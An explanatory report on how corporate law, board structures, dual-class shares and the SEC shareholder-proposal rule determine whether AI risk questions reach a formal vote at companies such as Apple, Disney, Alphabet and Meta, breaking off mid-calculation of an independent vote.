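# Procedural Mechanisms That Keep AI Risk off Corporate Governance Agendas

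## What a formal governance agenda is and how a question gets onto it

Corporate governance is the set of laws, contracts and internal rules that determine who may decide what in a company. At companies that build advanced AI, it determines, among other things, who can delay a model's release or order an outside test of the model. Engineers, safety researchers and executives may discuss such questions, but their discussion has no legal force until the question reaches a body with authority over the company: the board of directors, a board committee, the shareholders' meeting, or a nonprofit or trust that appoints the board. The company's formal agenda consists of the matters that such a body must take up and decide.

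Procedures control what gets onto that agenda. A securities rule lets a company leave certain shareholder resolutions off the ballot, and a committee's charter may list some subjects and omit others. Most of these procedures predate concern about AI, but they can determine whether anyone with legal authority ever has to answer a question about it.

### Who can decide what

State law allocates power inside a US company, and for large companies that is usually Delaware law. Roughly 65 per cent of S&P 500 companies had Delaware charters in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a primer for members of Congress. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who manage it, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors normally act by majority vote at a meeting, but they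 can act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing.

The board leaves daily decisions, which would ordinarily include the release of a new model, to officers (the chief executive and other senior managers). Directors may rely in good faith on what officers and experts report, so what a board knows about a risk depends heavily on what those people choose to tell it. The statute's section on boards contains no rule about who sets the agenda, and it gives no employee or safety team a right to add an item. Directors have a duty to monitor serious risks, but they have wide discretion over how to do so.

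A board can also act through committees. A Delaware board may set up a committee of one or more directors and give it nearly all of the board's powers over the business. The committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules), and it cannot approve or recommend a measure that the law reserves for a shareholder vote, other than the election or removal of directors. A board could therefore lawfully give three directors the power to stop a model release, or a charter that only lets them receive reports. Either group might be called a "safety committee", and an outsider could tell which kind it was only by reading the documents that created it.

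Shareholders vote on the election of directors, mergers, changes to the charter and certain executive pay plans, but they do not run the company. They can also remove a director with a majority of the votes, with some exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove one unless the charter says otherwise. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

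A shareholder who wants a vote on something else can submit a shareholder proposal, a resolution for the company's annual meeting. A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, sets out when a listed company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will vote on. The vast majority of these proposals are advisory, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, long ago concluded that state law generally forbids proposals that order a company to act. Proposed bylaw amendments are the main exception. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC*, a guide to the grounds for omitting a proposal, lists as the first substantive ground that the proposal is not a proper subject under state law, usually because its sponsor framed it as a requirement. To get a proposal onto the ballot, a sponsor therefore usually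 has to word it as a request, which does not bind the company even if it passes.

The federal proxy rules cover companies that have listed their shares or have passed certain thresholds of assets and shareholder numbers. At a start-up outside those rules, a question gets onto the agenda mainly through people with board seats, and no federal rule requires the company to circulate anyone else's question. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, take seats on the board and often hold most of the votes. This gives them influence over the budget, the hiring and firing of senior managers, and any sale of the company.

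### Never put, advisory or binding

Suppose someone wants an AI company to hold back a new model until outside testers have examined it. The question may never reach anyone with formal authority. The company may leave a shareholder proposal on it out of its proxy statement, the safety committee's charter may not cover releases, or executives may settle the matter among themselves. In these cases there is no vote, and often no public record.

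Alternatively, the question may go to people who can only advise the board. Even if 80 per cent of the votes at an annual meeting favour outside testing, the board can still release the model without it. Advice can nevertheless influence a board. Sanford Lewis, in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, written on behalf of investors who want to keep the rule, quotes a 2022 release in which the SEC credits shareholder campaigns with helping to establish annual director elections and majority-vote standards. Such pressure works partly because directors need votes to keep their seats, so a director whose seat depends on a founder's votes has less reason to worry about it.

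A decision is binding when management is legally required to carry it out. Votes by the board are binding, and so are votes by a committee acting within its delegated powers. A binding decision can also reject a proposal. If directors hear the case for outside testing and then vote to release the model without it, they have decided the question, and the supporters of testing got a hearing even though they lost.

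Even formal authority does not guarantee the result. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the case of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. (Fried had served as an expert witness in an arbitration over one of the disputes.) Unilever agreed that a board controlled by independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 that board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The following year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

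### Structures that determine who holds the votes

Dual-class shares carry different numbers of votes for the same economic stake, and the term commonly extends to companies with three or more classes. The Delaware Code requires the charter to set out the powers of each class. In a company with 100 shares, for example, a founder might own 10 that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder would then have 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the capital. If the founder votes against a proposal and 60 per cent of the remaining votes favour it, the official result is about 28 per cent in favour. The independent vote, which leaves out the controlling holder's votes, is 60 per cent in favour.

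The New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual* defines a controlled company as a listed company in which one person, group or other company holds more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq applies the same threshold, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *What is a NYSE Control Company Anyway*, and both exchanges exempt controlled companies from the requirement that a majority of directors be independent.

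A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This duty governs how directors weigh a question that reaches them. It does not in itself require a vote on any particular risk, and whoever holds the votes still chooses the directors.

Nonprofit control means that a nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI. In a related arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors. Delaware law permits such arrangements by allowing a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors.

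Mission-minded control has precedents, but Fried and Reiter think the AI companies differ from most of them. The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation control commercial companies and have missions closely aligned with what investors want, whereas self-appointed people at OpenAI and Anthropic can decide how much profit to give up for the benefit of humanity. The standard criticism is that such guardians will yield to investors, because the company needs money and its employees hold equity. Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians who answer to nobody may harm investors and set back their own mission. They count only three companies in this category, so there is little evidence for either prediction.

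### Power that works by preventing decisions

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to study questions that never come up for decision. The dispute began with research on who held power in American towns, in which one camp examined actual decisions and found that power was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected in *Two Faces of Power* that this method missed a second face of power, the ability to keep a matter from being decided at all. They advised researchers to begin with the "mobilization of bias" in an institution, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for the way its values and procedures favour some issues over others.

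Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined nondecision-making as the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They distinguished this from deciding not to act, which happens only after a question has come up. One of their examples comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had grievances but didn't raise them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. As a result, no one had to decide whether to refuse them.

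Bachrach and Baratz themselves raised the difficulty of proving that power kept something from happening. They argued that although a non-decision can't be observed, a researcher can find the submerged grievance, describe the rules and values that weigh against it, and study how the two interact. They also expected that when such a grievance did surface, its opponents would probably use the rules against it openly and consciously, giving researchers conduct to examine.

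Critics found this unconvincing. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, observed that no scholar, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done field research explicitly on non-decisions, and argued that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. He complained that by 1970 Bachrach and Baratz had stretched the definition so far that a decision-maker seemed to commit a non-decision every time he won. Their research on Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as non-decisions. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, pointed out that the concept also failed to distinguish covert control by particular people from the general bias of an institution.

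Wolfinger's objection about data has less force for shareholder proposals, because a company that intends to omit one must notify the SEC and explain why, which leaves a dated record of its reasons. Questions for the board are harder to trace. Delaware law requires an officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings, but companies rarely publish those minutes. If a researcher never raised a question because they expected a refusal, there may be no record at all. The known cases therefore lean towards questions that someone kept pressing, or that came out later through a lawsuit or a leak.

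### Testing whether a procedure made a difference

Given these limits, a claim that some procedure kept AI risk off a company's agenda needs more than the existence of the procedure. The same five questions apply to each of the cases below:

1. What question did someone raise?
2. Through which channel did they raise it?
3. What procedure met it?
4. What happened next?
5. Would the outcome have differed without the procedure?

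The last is usually the hardest, because it concerns something that did not happen. Wolfinger mentions that the political scientist Andrew McFarland suggested comparing places to reveal non-events that might have occurred in one of them, and the same approach works for companies. If similar proposals reach a vote at one company but not at another, the difference is some evidence of what the procedure did.

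According to the Congressional Research Service, a shareholder of the Greyhound bus company submitted a proposal in 1951 recommending that the company consider ending racially segregated seating in the South. SEC staff concluded that, under guidance from 1945, this was not a proper subject for shareholder action, which gave Greyhound a ground for omitting the proposal. Without that guidance, shareholders could have held an advisory vote on the recommendation, though the directors could have ignored the result. The staff's conclusion does not establish whether the procedure also prolonged segregated seating.

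Greyhound also shows why the effect of guidance and the intent behind it need separate evidence. The 1945 guidance responded to an inquiry about proposals on dividend taxes, antitrust enforcement and federal legislation, which the company had no apparent power to implement. Nobody had asked about bus seating, but the guidance applied to it too. The effect of the SEC's next step is harder to call unintended, because in 1952 it adopted an exclusion for proposals submitted mainly to promote "general economic, political, racial, religious, social or similar causes".

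The exclusion for proposals about a company's ordinary business dates from 1954, so its drafters cannot have meant to keep AI off the ballot. A company that invokes it against a particular AI proposal may have a different motive. Bachrach and Baratz answered the charge that their approach required mind-reading by pointing out that courts regularly infer intent from behaviour. For a company, the relevant behaviour includes the timing of a rule change and what executives wrote to one another about it.

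Most of these procedures also exist for ordinary reasons. A company with thousands of shareholders cannot put its daily business decisions to a shareholder vote, and central management has well-known benefits, even though it allows managers to pursue their own interests at the owners' expense. Critics of Rule 14a-8 argue that many proposals promote social or political aims unrelated to the value of the shares and are a costly distraction for management. When the SEC proposed repealing the rule in September 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), instead justified the repeal in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4* by arguing that the states, not the SEC, have authority over what shareholders may vote on.

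Founders who keep extra votes often defend them as protection from short-term investors, since secure control lets a company spend for years on work that brings no early return. At an AI company, that could include expensive safety research that impatient shareholders would rather cut. The votes also protect the founder from shareholders who want more caution.

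## The SEC shareholder proposal rule, from Apple in 2024 to the 2026 season

Rule 14a-8 is the main way for an outside shareholder to put a question about AI to a vote at a listed US company. For decades, SEC staff informally judged whether companies could leave proposals out. In January 2024 they declined to support requests by Apple and Disney to omit proposals on AI. By August 2026 the staff had stopped answering such requests altogether, and a month later the SEC proposed to repeal the rule.

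### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A sponsor must have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, and must keep the shares until the meeting. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including the supporting statement. The sponsor must also offer the company times to discuss the proposal. For a regular annual meeting, the company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement.

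If the sponsor misses one of these requirements, the company can omit the proposal on procedural grounds, usually after giving the sponsor 14 days to correct the mistake. Rule 14a-8 also contains thirteen substantive grounds for exclusion. In the rule's own order, a company may omit a proposal if:

1. it is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law;
2. carrying it out would make the company break the law;
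3. it breaks the proxy rules, for example through materially false statements;
4. it pursues a personal grievance or interest;
5. it concerns operations too small to matter to the company (economic relevance);
6. the company lacks the power to carry it out;
7. it deals with the company's ordinary business;
8. it interferes with the election of directors;
9. it directly conflicts with one of the company's own proposals;
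10. the company has already substantially implemented it;
11. it duplicates another proposal for the same meeting;
12. it repeats a subject that won too few votes in recent years;
13. it concerns specific amounts of dividends.

The company must send its reasons for omitting the proposal to the SEC and the sponsor at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. The company bears the burden of showing that a ground for omission applies. Until late 2025, companies usually combined this notice with a request for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal. The sponsor could reply. According to Lewis, the staff then answered in a few sentences, finding "some basis" for the company's view or saying they were "unable to concur".

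These letters were not binding, and only a court could decide whether an exclusion was valid. But most companies included a proposal in their proxy materials when the staff did not agree that they could exclude it. *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season*, a memorandum by Gerber and Gim from the law firm Skadden, says a favourable letter also protected the company's reputation. Investors and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how to vote) accepted the outcome even when they would have liked a vote.

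In the 2024 proxy season, the annual round of shareholder meetings, companies made 251 requests, of which SEC staff granted 55 per cent and rejected 24 per cent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Proxy Season Review* (2024). Ordinary business was the most successful ground, with 65 requests granted.

### Ordinary business and economic relevance

The ordinary business exclusion matters most for AI, because a technology company's decisions about AI are also decisions about its products. The SEC explained the exclusion in a 1998 release, which Apple's lawyers quoted at length in correspondence the SEC (2024) published with its reply. The exclusion is meant to leave ordinary business problems to managers and directors, because shareholders cannot practically solve them at an annual meeting. The release sets out two considerations.

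One is the proposal's subject. Some tasks are so fundamental to running a company from day to day that shareholders could not oversee them directly. The SEC's examples include hiring and firing, production quality and the choice of suppliers. An exception covers proposals that focus on a social policy issue so significant that it "transcends" day-to-day business. A sponsor can't avoid the test by asking for a report, because since 1983 the staff have looked at the subject of the report.

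The other consideration is micromanagement. Even if the issue is significant, a company may omit a proposal that probes too deeply into complex matters on which shareholders as a group could not make an informed judgment. Intricate detail or a demand for one specific method can count against a proposal. A request for a report on how the board oversees AI would therefore have a better chance than a list of tests that a model must pass before release. This tends to push sponsors towards requesting general disclosure, even when they want a particular safety measure.

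The economic relevance exclusion covers operations that account for less than 5 per cent of a company's assets, net earnings and gross sales, unless they are otherwise significantly related to its business. It would be a poor fit for a company that mainly develops AI, but might work better for one that uses a little AI in a minor line of business.

The staff have changed how they judge significance several times. In November 2021 they issued Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, a public note on how they would apply the rule. They said they would ask whether an issue had "a broad societal impact" and would no longer ask whether it was significant for the particular company. They also said that asking for detail or a timetable would not automatically make a proposal micromanagement. These standards were in force when the first large group of AI proposals arrived.

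### The AFL-CIO's proposals at Apple and Disney

The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labour unions, submitted a proposal to Apple in September 2023 through its equity index funds. The federation asked Apple to publish a "transparency report" on its use of AI in its business operations and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The supporting statement raised concerns about bias in personnel decisions, mass layoffs, privacy, election deepfakes, and training AI on copyrighted works without consent or payment. It did not address loss of control over AI systems or other catastrophic risks.

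Apple told the SEC in October that it intended to omit the proposal. Its lawyers argued that the report could cover almost every part of the business, from product research to energy use in its buildings. They compared AI with earlier technologies that SEC staff had left to management, such as smart electricity meters at the utility PG&E. They classed ethical guidelines as general business ethics, and bias and job losses as workforce management. They conceded that some novel uses of AI could raise significant policy issues, but said the request was too broad to focus on them. They also argued that the request would micromanage Apple by making it report on every use of AI.

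The proposal's breadth supported two of Apple's arguments. A narrower request might not have avoided objection, since a company can argue that the choice of technology for a single product belongs to management.

The AFL-CIO replied in November with evidence that AI had become a public controversy. It cited several congressional hearings that year and a database listing nearly 1,200 AI incidents and controversies since 2009, including 192 in 2023. It also noted that Microsoft had already published a standard for responsible AI, which made it harder to argue that disclosure was impractical.

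At Disney, four New York City pension funds co-filed a proposal with the AFL-CIO. The filers also asked the company to explain "the Board's role in overseeing AI usage" (SEC, 2024, file on Disney), so their proposal dealt more directly with who inside a company has to decide about AI. Disney's lawyers nevertheless made much the same case as Apple's, with many of the same precedents.

SEC staff rejected both companies' requests to exclude the proposals on 3 January 2024. Their almost identical letters said that each proposal "transcends ordinary business matters and does not seek to micromanage the Company", and gave no further reasons. The AFL-CIO had AI proposals pending at four other technology companies at the time, according to The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024).

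Apple's shareholders voted the proposal down on 28 February, according to *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company's AI use* (2024). It won 37.5 per cent of the vote, and an AI proposal at Netflix later won 43.3 per cent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* (2024). Both results were high for a new subject, but most AI proposals did worse. Debevoise's *2024 Proxy Season in Review* (2024) counted twelve AI proposals by the end of June, compared with four in 2023. None of the twelve passed, and the review described support as generally low.

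The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, lists the Disney proposal as "On Proxy" for 2024 in a database entry (ICCR (2024)), and ESG Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* gave 3 April as the expected date of the vote. Neither source establishes that the vote took place, and it is unclear whether the sponsors withdrew the proposal in return for some commitment.

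Apple is one of the few cases where the procedure's effect is fairly easy to judge. The company had said in writing that it intended to omit the AFL-CIO's proposal, and it printed the proposal after the SEC staff refused to agree to the omission. Without the staff's review, the AFL-CIO would probably have had to sue or give up. The review put an AI question on the formal agenda of one of the world's largest companies, although the vote was only advisory.

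### How the SEC staff withdrew

The SEC staff changed course in February 2025 with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. *The 2026 Proxy Season*, a review by Zepralka, Perry and other lawyers at Mayer Brown, reports that the bulletin came out when the season was already well under way, rescinded earlier guidance that had favoured shareholders, and set out the staff's views on the ordinary business and economic relevance exclusions. A policy issue now had to be significant to the company that received the proposal.

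This did not necessarily hurt AI proposals at AI companies. Apple had told the staff that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every one of its products", which in 2023 was an argument for treating AI as ordinary business. Under the new bulletin, a sponsor could quote the same words to show that AI was significant for Apple. Showing this would be harder at a company that makes little use of AI.

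SEC chairman Paul Atkins went further in an October 2025 speech, calling for "a fundamental reassessment" of the rule and questioning whether advisory (non-binding) proposals were proper under Delaware law. McDermott's *SEC steps back from the shareholder proposal game* sets out the argument. Some Delaware experts had suggested that state law gives shareholders no inherent right to vote on advisory proposals. If a company's charter and bylaws do not create that right either, such a proposal may not be a proper subject for shareholders, and the company could omit it on the first of the thirteen grounds. Atkins said he had "high confidence" that SEC staff would accept this position if a company's lawyers gave a formal opinion supporting it.

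If proposals that request action are improper, as well as those that order it, a sponsor at a Delaware company would be left mainly with proposals to amend the bylaws, which are an awkward way to ask about a particular model or risk.

On 17 November 2025 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would stop reviewing most requests for the 2026 season, citing the large body of existing guidance and a shortage of resources after the government shutdown. It would still review requests on the state-law ground that Atkins had raised. On any other ground, a company that wanted a letter only had to state, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion. The staff would then reply, without checking the claim, that they did not object. McDermott's lawyers noted that a company could claim a reasonable basis even where the staff had rejected exclusion in earlier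 letters.

Lewis and the other petitioning investors object that these letters reversed the burden of proof. The rule requires the company to justify an exclusion, but the staff accepted the company's word and did not consider the sponsor's reply. But the letters did not make an exclusion lawful, and a sponsor could still go to court.

The Division ended what remained of the process on 14 August 2026. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* said the Division would no longer answer any no-action request, including those on the state-law ground, or send letters of no objection. The change took effect immediately and lasts until the Division announces otherwise. Companies must still file their notices and reasons. The Division said it wanted to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings, and cited a 1976 release in which the SEC noted that its staff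 did not have to reply to these notices.

According to a footnote, no company had asked to exclude a proposal on the state-law ground during the season. Atkins's argument about advisory proposals was therefore never tested before the staff, although he had invited companies to make it.

### What companies did without a referee

Companies did not exclude the vast majority of proposals after the staff stopped reviewing them, although some investors had feared they would. Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*, which summarises a report that favours restoring staff review, counts 155 exclusions by 15 April 2026, down from 197 by the same date in 2025. Companies also filed over 100 fewer notices of exclusion. News reports in June also suggested that the feared exclusions had not happened, according to IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy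 referee* (2026), which cites Reuters for the share of known proposals that reached proxy statements.

| Measure | 2025 season | 2026 season | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 951 | about 789 | Zepralka and colleagues |
| Exclusions by 15 April | 197 | 155 | Altiorem |
| Known proposals included by 15 June | 59% | 66% | IR Impact |
| AI proposals | 18 | 20 | Zepralka and colleagues |

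Altiorem estimates that exclusions fell by about 21 per cent, but that submissions also fell by about 20 per cent. The share of submitted proposals that companies excluded therefore barely changed, from roughly 21 per cent in 2025 to 20 per cent in 2026. This evidence counts against the claim that the SEC's withdrawal increased exclusion overall, but it does not establish that the withdrawal made companies more willing to hold votes. The higher share of proposals in proxy statements could partly reflect sponsors withdrawing fewer proposals.

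The choice of baseline also matters, because Staff Legal Bulletin 14M already applied in the 2025 season. In 2024 the staff granted about 138 requests (55 per cent of 251), while Gerber and Gim count about 165 exclusions by early July 2026. The two counts may not cover exactly the same period or kinds of exclusion, but 2026 does not look unusually open to shareholder proposals compared with 2024.

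Gerber and Gim attribute the companies' restraint to practical risks. A sponsor might sue, which could delay the annual meeting. The sponsor might also raise the matter at the meeting under the company's bylaws and pay to solicit votes itself, or campaign against the directors responsible. Since most environmental and social proposals were going to lose anyway, many companies decided it was easier to print them.

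By Altiorem's count, 35 per cent of exclusions rested on technical grounds, about half of them alleged defects in proof of ownership. Ordinary business accounted for 28 per cent. In about 64 per cent of those cases, earlier staff letters did not clearly settle the matter, mostly because the proposal was new or the sponsor had revised it. About 22 per cent of the ordinary business exclusions, which would be nine or ten proposals, appeared to contradict established staff precedent. Companies claimed to have already substantially implemented the proposal in 23 per cent of all exclusions, up from 7.8 and 11.6 per cent in the two previous seasons.

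The threat of a lawsuit protects shareholders who can afford to sue. Gerber and Gim, who write for companies, think companies may face litigation risk only from institutions, and they report that individual investors submitted most of the excluded proposals. One individual, John Chevedden, submitted about 45 per cent of them, which mostly reflects how few people use the rule regularly. In January 2026 the SEC also made it harder for smaller sponsors to campaign by barring shareholders with less than $5 million in a company's stock from using the agency's public filing system to communicate before annual meetings.

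Companies may exclude more proposals in future seasons. Gerber and Gim found little sign that investors punished directors for exclusions. Of roughly 100 governance committee chairs who stood for re-election, the vast majority won over 90 per cent of the vote. Lewis and the other petitioners argue that companies were cautious because they thought the suspension was temporary, and would exclude far more if it became permanent. The 2027 season will be a better test of that prediction, if the rule survives until then.

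### AI proposals in 2025 and 2026

Zepralka and colleagues report that since 2024 an average of 90 per cent of AI proposals a year have appeared in proxy statements and gone to a shareholder vote. At that rate, about two of the 20 proposals in 2026 would not have reached a vote, because either the company excluded them or the sponsor withdrew them. None of the six lawsuits over exclusions that year concerned AI.

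This makes it hard to accept Lewis's claim that the SEC's withdrawal disadvantaged proposals on the role and risks of AI, at least as a claim about numbers. More AI proposals arrived in 2026 than in 2025, even though the total number of proposals fell by about a sixth. Lewis's reasoning is still plausible, because the staff had issued little guidance on AI and companies were more likely to exclude proposals without a clear precedent. But if the withdrawal kept AI questions off ballots, it probably did so in a small number of cases or by discouraging sponsors from filing.

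Shareholders asked Amazon for a report on how it would meet its climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand from artificial intelligence and data centers". According to *AI Proxy Wars* (Rinkerman, 2025), Amazon told SEC staff on 20 January 2025 that it wished to exclude the proposal. The proposal still appeared as Item 7 in that year's proxy statement.

By 2026 sponsors were asking about a wider range of subjects. Many still wanted a general report on AI use, ethical guidelines and the board's role. Others asked about misinformation, the use of personal data in generative AI, military applications, energy demand or job losses. Votes at Alphabet and Meta need separate treatment because the founders hold shares with extra votes, so the official percentages understate support among other shareholders.

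Withdrawals are harder to interpret, since a sponsor may withdraw because the company has agreed to do what it wanted or because it expects to lose. A sponsor who gives up early may also give no public explanation. Minerva Analytics thought the SEC's change had probably contributed to the withdrawal of some proposals meant for Apple's 2026 meeting.

Low support may soon keep more AI proposals off the ballot than the ordinary business exclusion does. In 2026 AI proposals won between 0 and 26 per cent of the vote, with a median of about 10 per cent. Under the resubmission ground, a company may omit a repeat proposal if the subject won less than 5 per cent in its first vote, less than 15 per cent in its second within five years, or less than 25 per cent in its third. A proposal that keeps winning 10 per cent can therefore return once, and the company may then exclude it until three years after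 the last vote. Sponsors can avoid this by changing the subject, but then they can't build support for one demand over many years.

### Three court decisions on ordinary business

Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts fewer than 30 lawsuits over shareholder proposals in the previous 50 years. In 2026, six sponsors sued six companies. Three of the companies soon settled. AT&T agreed to print a proposal on workforce diversity data, PepsiCo agreed to print one on the treatment of animals, and Axon agreed to disclose its political contributions for five years.

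Jones Day's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores The Need For Shareholder Proposal Reform* (2026) compares the other three cases, which produced rulings on ordinary business. Fonds des Missions, a Canadian charity, asked UnitedHealth for a report on the health care consequences of its acquisitions over ten years. A federal court in Washington, DC, sided with the company because the request could cover mundane parts of the business and did not focus on health care policy.

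The same court refused to order the insurer Chubb to print a proposal from As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy group. As You Sow wanted Chubb to assess whether it could recover climate-related losses from those responsible for them. The court held that decisions about such claims are at "the very core" of an insurer's ordinary business and was not persuaded that the proposal focused enough on climate change.

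New York State's pension fund won its case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club over a shareholder proposal asking the company to assess deforestation risks in its private-label brands. BJ's argued that the proposal concerned supply-chain management, but a federal court in Massachusetts found that it focused on deforestation and therefore went beyond day-to-day business. BJ's had to include the proposal, though the fund withdrew it before the meeting.

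Jones Day reconciles the rulings by what each proposal focused on. The BJ's proposal addressed deforestation directly, while the other two approached a social issue through a particular business decision. If that is right, wording matters a great deal, and a proposal becomes easier to exclude the more closely it concerns what the company actually does, an odd result that Jones Day criticises.

AI developers would benefit from that logic. A proposal that asks a company to delay a model until outsiders have tested it concerns the core of the company's business, much as claims decisions do at Chubb. A request for a general assessment of AI's dangers looks more like the BJ's proposal and would probably have a better chance in court, but it would also give directors less to decide. Another court could rule differently, since there are only three rulings and all of them were on requests for an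 injunction before a full trial.

### The proposal to repeal the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority under the Securities Exchange Act, has inhibited the development of state law, and rests on justifications many of which have proved unfounded or become less compelling. Atkins adds that narrowing the rule would not solve the problem, because the SEC would still have to decide questions such as what counts as ordinary business.

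The conflicting court decisions give this argument some force. Jones Day points out that for many companies the social issue and the business are the same thing, since an insurer has to deal with climate losses and a health company with health policy. A strict reading of the exclusion would then cover almost everything. Another SEC commissioner, Hester Peirce, has suggested the less drastic remedy of requiring sponsors to have a more meaningful economic stake in the company.

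The investors filed their petition before the SEC published its plan, but they expected something like it. The signatories include Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, who brought the case against BJ's. They want to keep the thirteen grounds and restore staff review, with two weeks for the company and the sponsor to negotiate before the staff become involved. They also suggest ways to save staff time, such as the practice from 2019 to 2022 of recording most decisions in a simple chart and writing letters only when a point needed explaining. If the SEC will not review disputes at all, the petitioners would rather keep the existing federal rule and leave disputes to the courts than abolish the rule.

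The two sides also disagree about costs. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points against repeal, reports that the SEC estimates repeal would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. It also cites research that associates the passage of a governance proposal with a 1.3 per cent abnormal return on the company's shares. That research covers matters such as how shareholders elect directors, and is little evidence of the value of AI proposals, none of which has passed. Any value they have lies in disclosure, negotiation and early warning, which are harder to price.

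If the rule were repealed, state law and each company's own documents would determine whether a sponsor could use the company's proxy statement, and boards can often change the bylaws without a shareholder vote. Texas, for instance, already lets companies demand a much larger shareholding from sponsors. A shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting and send out separate proxy materials, but that costs far more than adding a page to the company's proxy statement. The SEC also wants to let management vote on proposals that its proxy card leaves out, using the shares of investors who return the card without ticking a box to refuse.

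The comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Until any repeal takes effect, a company that wants to omit an AI proposal must still file its reasons 80 days in advance, but a sponsor who disputes them will have to persuade the company or go to court.

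## Alphabet and Meta: shareholder votes under founder control

An AI proposal that reaches the ballot at Alphabet or Meta still can't pass without the founders' support. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold more than half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half at Meta. Their votes also make it hard to tell how much support a proposal has among other shareholders, because neither company publishes its results by share class.

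### Who holds the votes

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Page had 27.4 per cent of the votes in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3 per cent. Together they had a majority of 52.7 per cent. The shares that gave them those votes made up about 6 per cent of all Alphabet shares.

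Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, although both still sit on its board. Issuing stock to employees doesn't weaken the founders' control, because Alphabet uses nonvoting Class C shares. In June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million of these for the employee plan, which will dilute the founders' economic stake but not their votes.

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. In April 2026, Michael Frerichs, the Illinois state treasurer, wrote to other Meta shareholders on behalf of a college savings trust that owns Meta stock. His *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, which give him about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly 14 per cent of the economic interest. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) is consistent with this. It lists 341.8 million Class B shares for the directors and executives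 as a group, which works out at just under 61 per cent of all votes.

A shareholder proposal at Meta or Alphabet can win every outside vote and still fail by a wide margin if the founders oppose it. At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026, about 3.42 billion of the roughly 4.97 billion votes cast on each shareholder proposal belonged to Zuckerberg. A proposal supported by every other voter would have won 31 per cent. At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June, a proposal supported by everyone except Page and Brin would have won about 40 per cent.

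The same votes protect directors. John Elkann won re-election to Meta's board with 83 per cent of the vote, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Without Zuckerberg's votes he would have had about 45 per cent, so a Meta director can lose the support of most outside voters and keep the seat. The filing gives no reason for the opposition, and nothing suggests that it concerned AI.

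### Calculating the independent vote

Since the companies publish only combined totals, anyone who wants to know what other shareholders thought has to estimate it:

**independent vote = votes for ÷ (all votes cast − controller's votes)**

The formula assumes that the controller voted against the proposal. "All votes cast" here includes abstentions, which Alphabet counts as votes against, but excludes shares whose owners gave their brokers no instructions.

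In 2026 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, put the same proposal to both companies. It asked for an annual report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly in AI, including risks to public welfare. The sponsor was thinking of personal information collected online, copyrighted works and confidential business data. At Meta, about 504 million votes favoured the proposal:

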